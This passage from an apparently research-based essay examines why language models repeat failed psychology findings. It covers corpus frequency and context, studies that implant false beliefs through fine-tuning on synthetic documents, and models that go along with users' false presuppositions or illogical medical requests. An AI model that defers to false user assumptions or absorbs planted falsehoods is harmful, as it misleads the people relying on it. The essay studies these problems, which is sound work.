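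That is only an analogy. Gracia estimates that one large scientific collection never mentions the retraction for 79% of the retracted papers it contains. This is more relevant, but it doesn't cover failed replications. Nobody appears to have counted the passages in a training corpus that affirm or criticize ego depletion, or any similar finding.

### How the wording of a question can reverse the answer

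How often a model affirms a finding will depend on the question, even if the model exactly reproduces the proportions in a corpus that favours the finding nine to one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 passages about a finding affirm it and 100 report that it failed. Suppose also that the word "replicate" appears in 100 of the passages, 80 of them critical and 20 affirming.

| Passages | Affirm the finding | Report its failure | Share that affirm |
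|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word "replicate" | 880 | 20 | 98% |
| With the word "replicate" | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A model that matches these proportions affirms the finding in 98% of contexts without the word and in 20% of contexts with it. It will almost always answer yes to "Does willpower run out?" and usually answer no to "Did the willpower studies replicate?" Both answers come from the same 1,000 passages, so neither answer alone shows what the model has learned.

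The example also suggests that publishing more refutations would help less than one might expect. If 900 critical passages were added, and the same four-fifths of them used the word "replicate", critical passages would outnumber affirming ones by 1,000 to 900. But only 200 critical passages would lack the word, compared with 880 affirming ones, so the model would still affirm the finding in 81% of contexts without it (880 of 1,080). An assistant that always gives its most probable answer would affirm the finding every time someone asked about it without using the word.

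This is an extreme case, because nothing the model learns in one context carries over to the other. Real models carry over part of what they learn. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

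A model probably tends to repeat the claims that appear in its training data in contexts like the prompt's, rather than simply the claims that appear most often overall. This is harder to test than an effect of overall frequency, because a researcher has to count passages by context as well as by whether they support the finding.

### Experiments with conflicting text

Researchers can test the effect of frequency directly by writing the training text themselves. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

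The result depended on the kind of error. When the wrong solutions contained haphazard mistakes, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution got about 49% in a comparison limited to solutions of equal length. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs. The models did not favour the true version over one that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

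When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the models usually assigned a higher probability to the more common kind of solution. They assigned a higher probability to the false solution than to the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

In Krestnikov's experiments, consistency gave the correct solution an advantage over haphazard mistakes. With four mistakes for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the solutions. Hundreds of articles make the same claim about ego depletion in similar words, so training a model only to predict text wouldn't obviously make it less likely to repeat the claim. The criticism is more varied. Some critics report no effect, others a tiny one, and others an effect that depends on the task. The original claim might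 therefore have a similar advantage over the criticism, though Krestnikov didn't test this.

These results come from small models and mostly from artificial mathematics. The correct solution slightly outperformed one type of consistent error, an exception for which Krestnikov has no explanation. The contrast between haphazard and consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but these are still far smaller than leading chatbots, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

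### Whether models favour reliable sources

Frequency would matter less if models learned more from trustworthy text than from unreliable text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that they can. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained a model on statements about which alias stood for whom. Each statement began with one of two nonsense tags, one for statements that agreed with the rest of the training text and the other for statements that did not.

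The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, but with no other text to check them against. Its answers about the new aliases relied more on statements with the previously reliable tag. The effect was small, but it grew with model size.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on writing styles. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. After training, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 64% of comparisons, and scientific reports a higher probability than social media posts in 59%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The researchers also invented newspapers and varied how often the content of each matched other text. The model came to favour the newspapers whose content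 matched the majority.

A preference for formal writing would help with popular myths but not much with ego depletion, because the original studies and the replications are both in journals. It could make answers worse where critics have published mainly on blogs.

In both experiments, models treated a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, whether or not it was true. A failed replication contradicts most writing on its subject. If a model applied this standard to replications, it would learn less from them than from another article repeating the original claim. But it may treat replications like other journal articles, which usually agree with the rest of the corpus.

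Slocum and colleagues found no sign that a source's apparent credibility mattered. They trained a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Some versions of the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, some to invented ones, and some to nobody. The model learned the claim equally well from all of them. It learned better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the claim somewhat less persuasive on some tests.

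The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because the set-ups differed. Li and colleagues trained their model on two rival versions of each fact at once, while the documents in the cake experiment all agreed. The source of a statement may affect whether a model adopts it only when something else in the new text contradicts it.

Slocum and colleagues also found that plausible falsehoods were much easier to teach. The probability a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly it would hold the claim afterwards. Models usually learned the plausible claims from between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and held on to them even when told that their recent training had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as the one about gravity, took more text to teach, and the models abandoned them more easily. Ego depletion and power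 posing are plausible claims, so a model's general knowledge gives it little reason to reject them.

None of these experiments used ordinary refutations, which describe a claim and then explain why it is wrong. The nearest equivalent is the unreliable tag in the 2023 study. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model partly absorbed even the statements with that tag, although this made its answers slightly worse. They suspect that an alias and a name became associated because they appeared together. An article debunking power posing also puts "power posing" next to "testosterone" and "confidence", and might strengthen the association it is meant to break. But the result may not carry over to ordinary refutations, because the tag was a random string whose meaning the model had to learn, whereas models have seen the word "false" millions of times.

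### Models trained on real text

Facts Fade Fast also tests whether the majority view in a real corpus predicts models' answers. Vladika and colleagues found 512 medical questions on which a Cochrane review had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it concluded that they may help a little. Eight models had to classify each claim as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

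The eight models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. A model choosing at random among three options would do so 33% of the time, so several of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Vladika and colleagues take them as evidence that all eight models had memorised outdated knowledge.

OLMo 2 is the most informative case because its corpus is public and mentions the older reviews more often than the latest ones. OLMo 2 matched the latest verdicts slightly better than the outdated ones, and it had the lowest rate of outdated answers among the eight models. If frequency decided the answers, it should have favoured the old verdicts.

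This is weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because the mix of verdicts also affects the scores. The latest review supported the claim in 221 of the 512 cases (43%), and the outdated review in only 152 (30%). A model that always answered "supported" would therefore match more of the latest verdicts without having learned anything about either review. A model that always answered "not enough information" would appear to favour the outdated reviews. Also, the most common change between reviews was from insufficient evidence to a definite verdict, whereas a failed replication usually makes a confident claim less certain.

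Ceron and colleagues found a closer match between corpora and models in politics. They prompted each model to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, varying the wording and the instructions, and compared its positions on eight issues with those in its training text. The average correlation was 0.88. But the pretraining corpora were so similar (their average correlation with one another was 0.96) that a model's positions would probably correlate strongly even with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Political opinions also differ from factual claims in that a model can't use other facts to infer that a policy preference is false.

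### What post-training changes

Ceron and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 3, through its stages of training. Its political positions leaned the same way before and after post-training. This fits the premise that post-training leaves the majority view in place, but it is a weak test, because nobody was trying to reverse the lean and the post-training material leaned the same way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the two pretraining collections, and by 6.3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1 in the two post-training collections.

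Developers can use later training to override earlier training. The cake documents came to about 20 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions in a pretraining corpus, but they changed the answers of a model that had already been through post-training. A developer could presumably use the same method to teach a model about the failed replications of ego depletion. Doing this separately for every overturned finding would be impractical, and the training might also make the model doubt sound findings.

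Post-training may also affect how a model presents its evidence. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to use phrases such as "studies have shown" without naming any studies, while other models more often referred to particular reviews. They think GPT-4o probably acquired this style in post-training. Leaving out the names makes an outdated answer harder to catch, because the reader has no study to look up.

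### Models that accept the user's assumption

A model might repeat an overturned finding because the user's question assumes it is true. Richter and colleagues gave this explanation for why models failed to correct neuromyths in teachers' requests. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* similarly reports that models including GPT-4 went along with illogical medical requests that would produce false information, even though they had the information to recognise the problem.

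Models can become much less accurate when a question presupposes a claim more strongly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures this on a scale from 0 to 4. In one set of results, the accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, fell from 72.7% at level 0 to 15.5% at level 4 with reasoning switched off, and from 78.8% to 29.6% with a medium amount of reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell less with reasoning, from 80.0% to 55.2%.

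The training corpus was the same at every level, so the overall number of affirming passages can't explain these drops, but the number in contexts similar to the question might. People who write as though a claim is true usually believe it, so a question that assumes the claim is true resembles text written by its supporters. A model could therefore agree with the user just by matching its corpus.

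Post-training could also cause this behaviour, if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking a model the same question, including the user's stated belief, before and after post-training. If the belief affects only the later version's answer, post-training is responsible.

Stronger models may have less of this problem. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking for help and found that a student's suggested answer greatly shifted the probabilities that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, gave to the options. More capable models tended to be less affected.

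*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that methods for catching false assumptions can make models worse at ordinary questions, because a weak fact-checking step rejects assumptions that it can't prove. The paper adds that the usual tests hide this problem because they contain far more false assumptions than real conversations do. A model that objected to every psychology finding it couldn't verify would catch power posing, but would also wrongly correct people who asked about sound research.

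### Information the model has stored but not connected

Thelwall suggests that a model may have learned of a retraction without connecting it to the paper's title and abstract. If so, more reports of the same kind would help little unless some of them linked the paper's content to the retraction.

The 2023 experiment with aliases shows how easily such a connection can fail. The questions gave the model an alias and asked about the person. The model learned well from statements that put the alias before the person's name, but very badly from statements in the reverse order. The researchers relate this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A".

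A sentence such as "The editors have retracted the following article" puts the retraction before the title. A user starts from the title, or more often from the claim, so the model has to get from that to the retraction. Other text about the retraction may provide the connection in this order, since news stories often describe the study first.

The imbalance in print explains models' answers about retractions better than their answers about ego depletion. Supporters and critics both use the name "ego depletion", so a model trained on the criticism has had many chances to connect the criticism with the name.

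### Summaries that claim too much

Models also exaggerate findings when they are given the paper to summarize. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a limit on whom it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. For example, "participants in the trial improved" might become "the treatment improves symptoms".

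ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the conclusions of the studies they summarised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The 73% is a share of cases, although Dolan (2025), in the PsyPost news article *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, describes newer models' summaries as up to 73% more likely to overgeneralise. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o stated one in 65 of its summaries, and in 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies.

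Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The researchers counted any broadening of the original as a fault, without judging whether it was justified. Some broadening is harmless, such as putting a well-supported result in the present tense.

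Overgeneralising could explain why a chatbot that retrieves the 2010 power posing study turns a result from 42 people into general advice. A model can make that mistake with a single paper, whatever the balance of its training corpus. But the same tendency would turn a failed replication into the claim that power posing has no effect on anyone. Overgeneralising therefore explains why answers are too confident, but not why they favour the original finding. For that to happen, the model or the search tool has to select the original study over the replication.

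The problem is not universal, either. Summaries from the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the abstracts, and a lower temperature setting greatly reduced the problem in the models tested at different settings. Developers can apparently reduce it without changing how often each finding appears in the corpus.

### Why models reject most popular myths

The best models in the study of 50 psychological myths accepted only 8% of them. If models simply repeated the majority view, one might expect them to say that we use only 10% of our brains. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training data may contain more text refuting these myths than supporting them. They also consider that models may acquire a general ability to reject myths, but say they can't tell which explanation is right because most developers don't disclose their training data.

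The first suggestion is more plausible if only text from contexts similar to the prompt counts. Someone who believes a myth often takes it for granted, while someone debunking it states it in full and then says whether it is true. A prompt that asks whether a bare statement is "true" or "false" looks more like the debunking. In a lesson plan or a self-help book, the myth is more likely to appear as an assumption. The same models could then reject a neuromyth when asked about it directly but accept it in a teacher's request, as Richter and colleagues found.

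Koopman and Zuccon's results suggest that models have learned arguments both for and against the myths. The model that wrote their one-sided passages could argue either side of every myth, although for eight myths it refused to write the supporting passage until they changed the request. So a model that rarely endorses myths may still have learned from text that supports them.

Models don't do well on every set of myths. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave a 30-item questionnaire about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed more of the myths than the people did. If models had a general ability to recognise myths, it should have helped here too. The corpus may contain less debunking of autism myths than of the famous 50, but without a count this is a guess. An explanation that relies on unmeasured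 proportions can fit almost any result, which is a serious weakness of the frequency argument as people usually present it.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by changing only the number of refutations in a model's training text. Koopman and Zuccon propose training OLMo 2 further on text that supports or refutes myths. The same approach would work for failed replications, and researchers could run several versions of the test on a single model by randomly assigning findings to each version.

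They might choose 200 findings that failed to replicate and divide them into four groups of 50:

| Group | Change to the training text |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | None |
| Removed | Delete every passage that reports the failure |
| Added, research contexts | Add refutations in the style of articles and reviews until they match the affirming passages in number |
| Added, everyday contexts | Add the same number of refutations in the style of advice columns, lesson plans and interview tips |

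After training, the researchers would ask the model about each finding using a plain question, a practical request that assumes the finding is true, and a question about replication. They would do this before post-training, with the prompts written as text for the model to continue, and again afterward.

If the number of refutations matters most, adding either kind should reduce endorsement by about the same amount, and removing refutations should increase it. If context matters as much as the invented example implies, refutations in research contexts will mostly change answers to the question about replication, while everyday ones will change the model's advice to a job applicant. If neither addition makes much difference even before post-training, the frequency explanation is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. If the additions reduce endorsement before post-training but the effect then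 disappears from answers to practical requests, post-training is the cause.

Adding text is fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents on one claim, so generating 10,000 documents for each of 100 findings would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of further training. Removing text is much more expensive because a model can't easily unlearn a passage. Researchers would have to train a model from scratch without those passages, and would probably have to settle for a small one.

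Like the audit proposed earlier, the experiment would need to include findings that did replicate. The text about those findings would stay unchanged, to check that the added refutations had not simply made the model more likely to reject psychology findings in general.

A smaller first step would be to count the affirming and critical passages about each finding in OLMo's public corpus, sort them by context, and check whether the counts predict the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues have shown that a language model can classify positions in training documents reasonably well. A correlation would not prove that the passages caused the answers, since findings with many critics may also have the weakest evidence. But if the counts did not predict the answers at all, there would be little reason to run the larger experiment.
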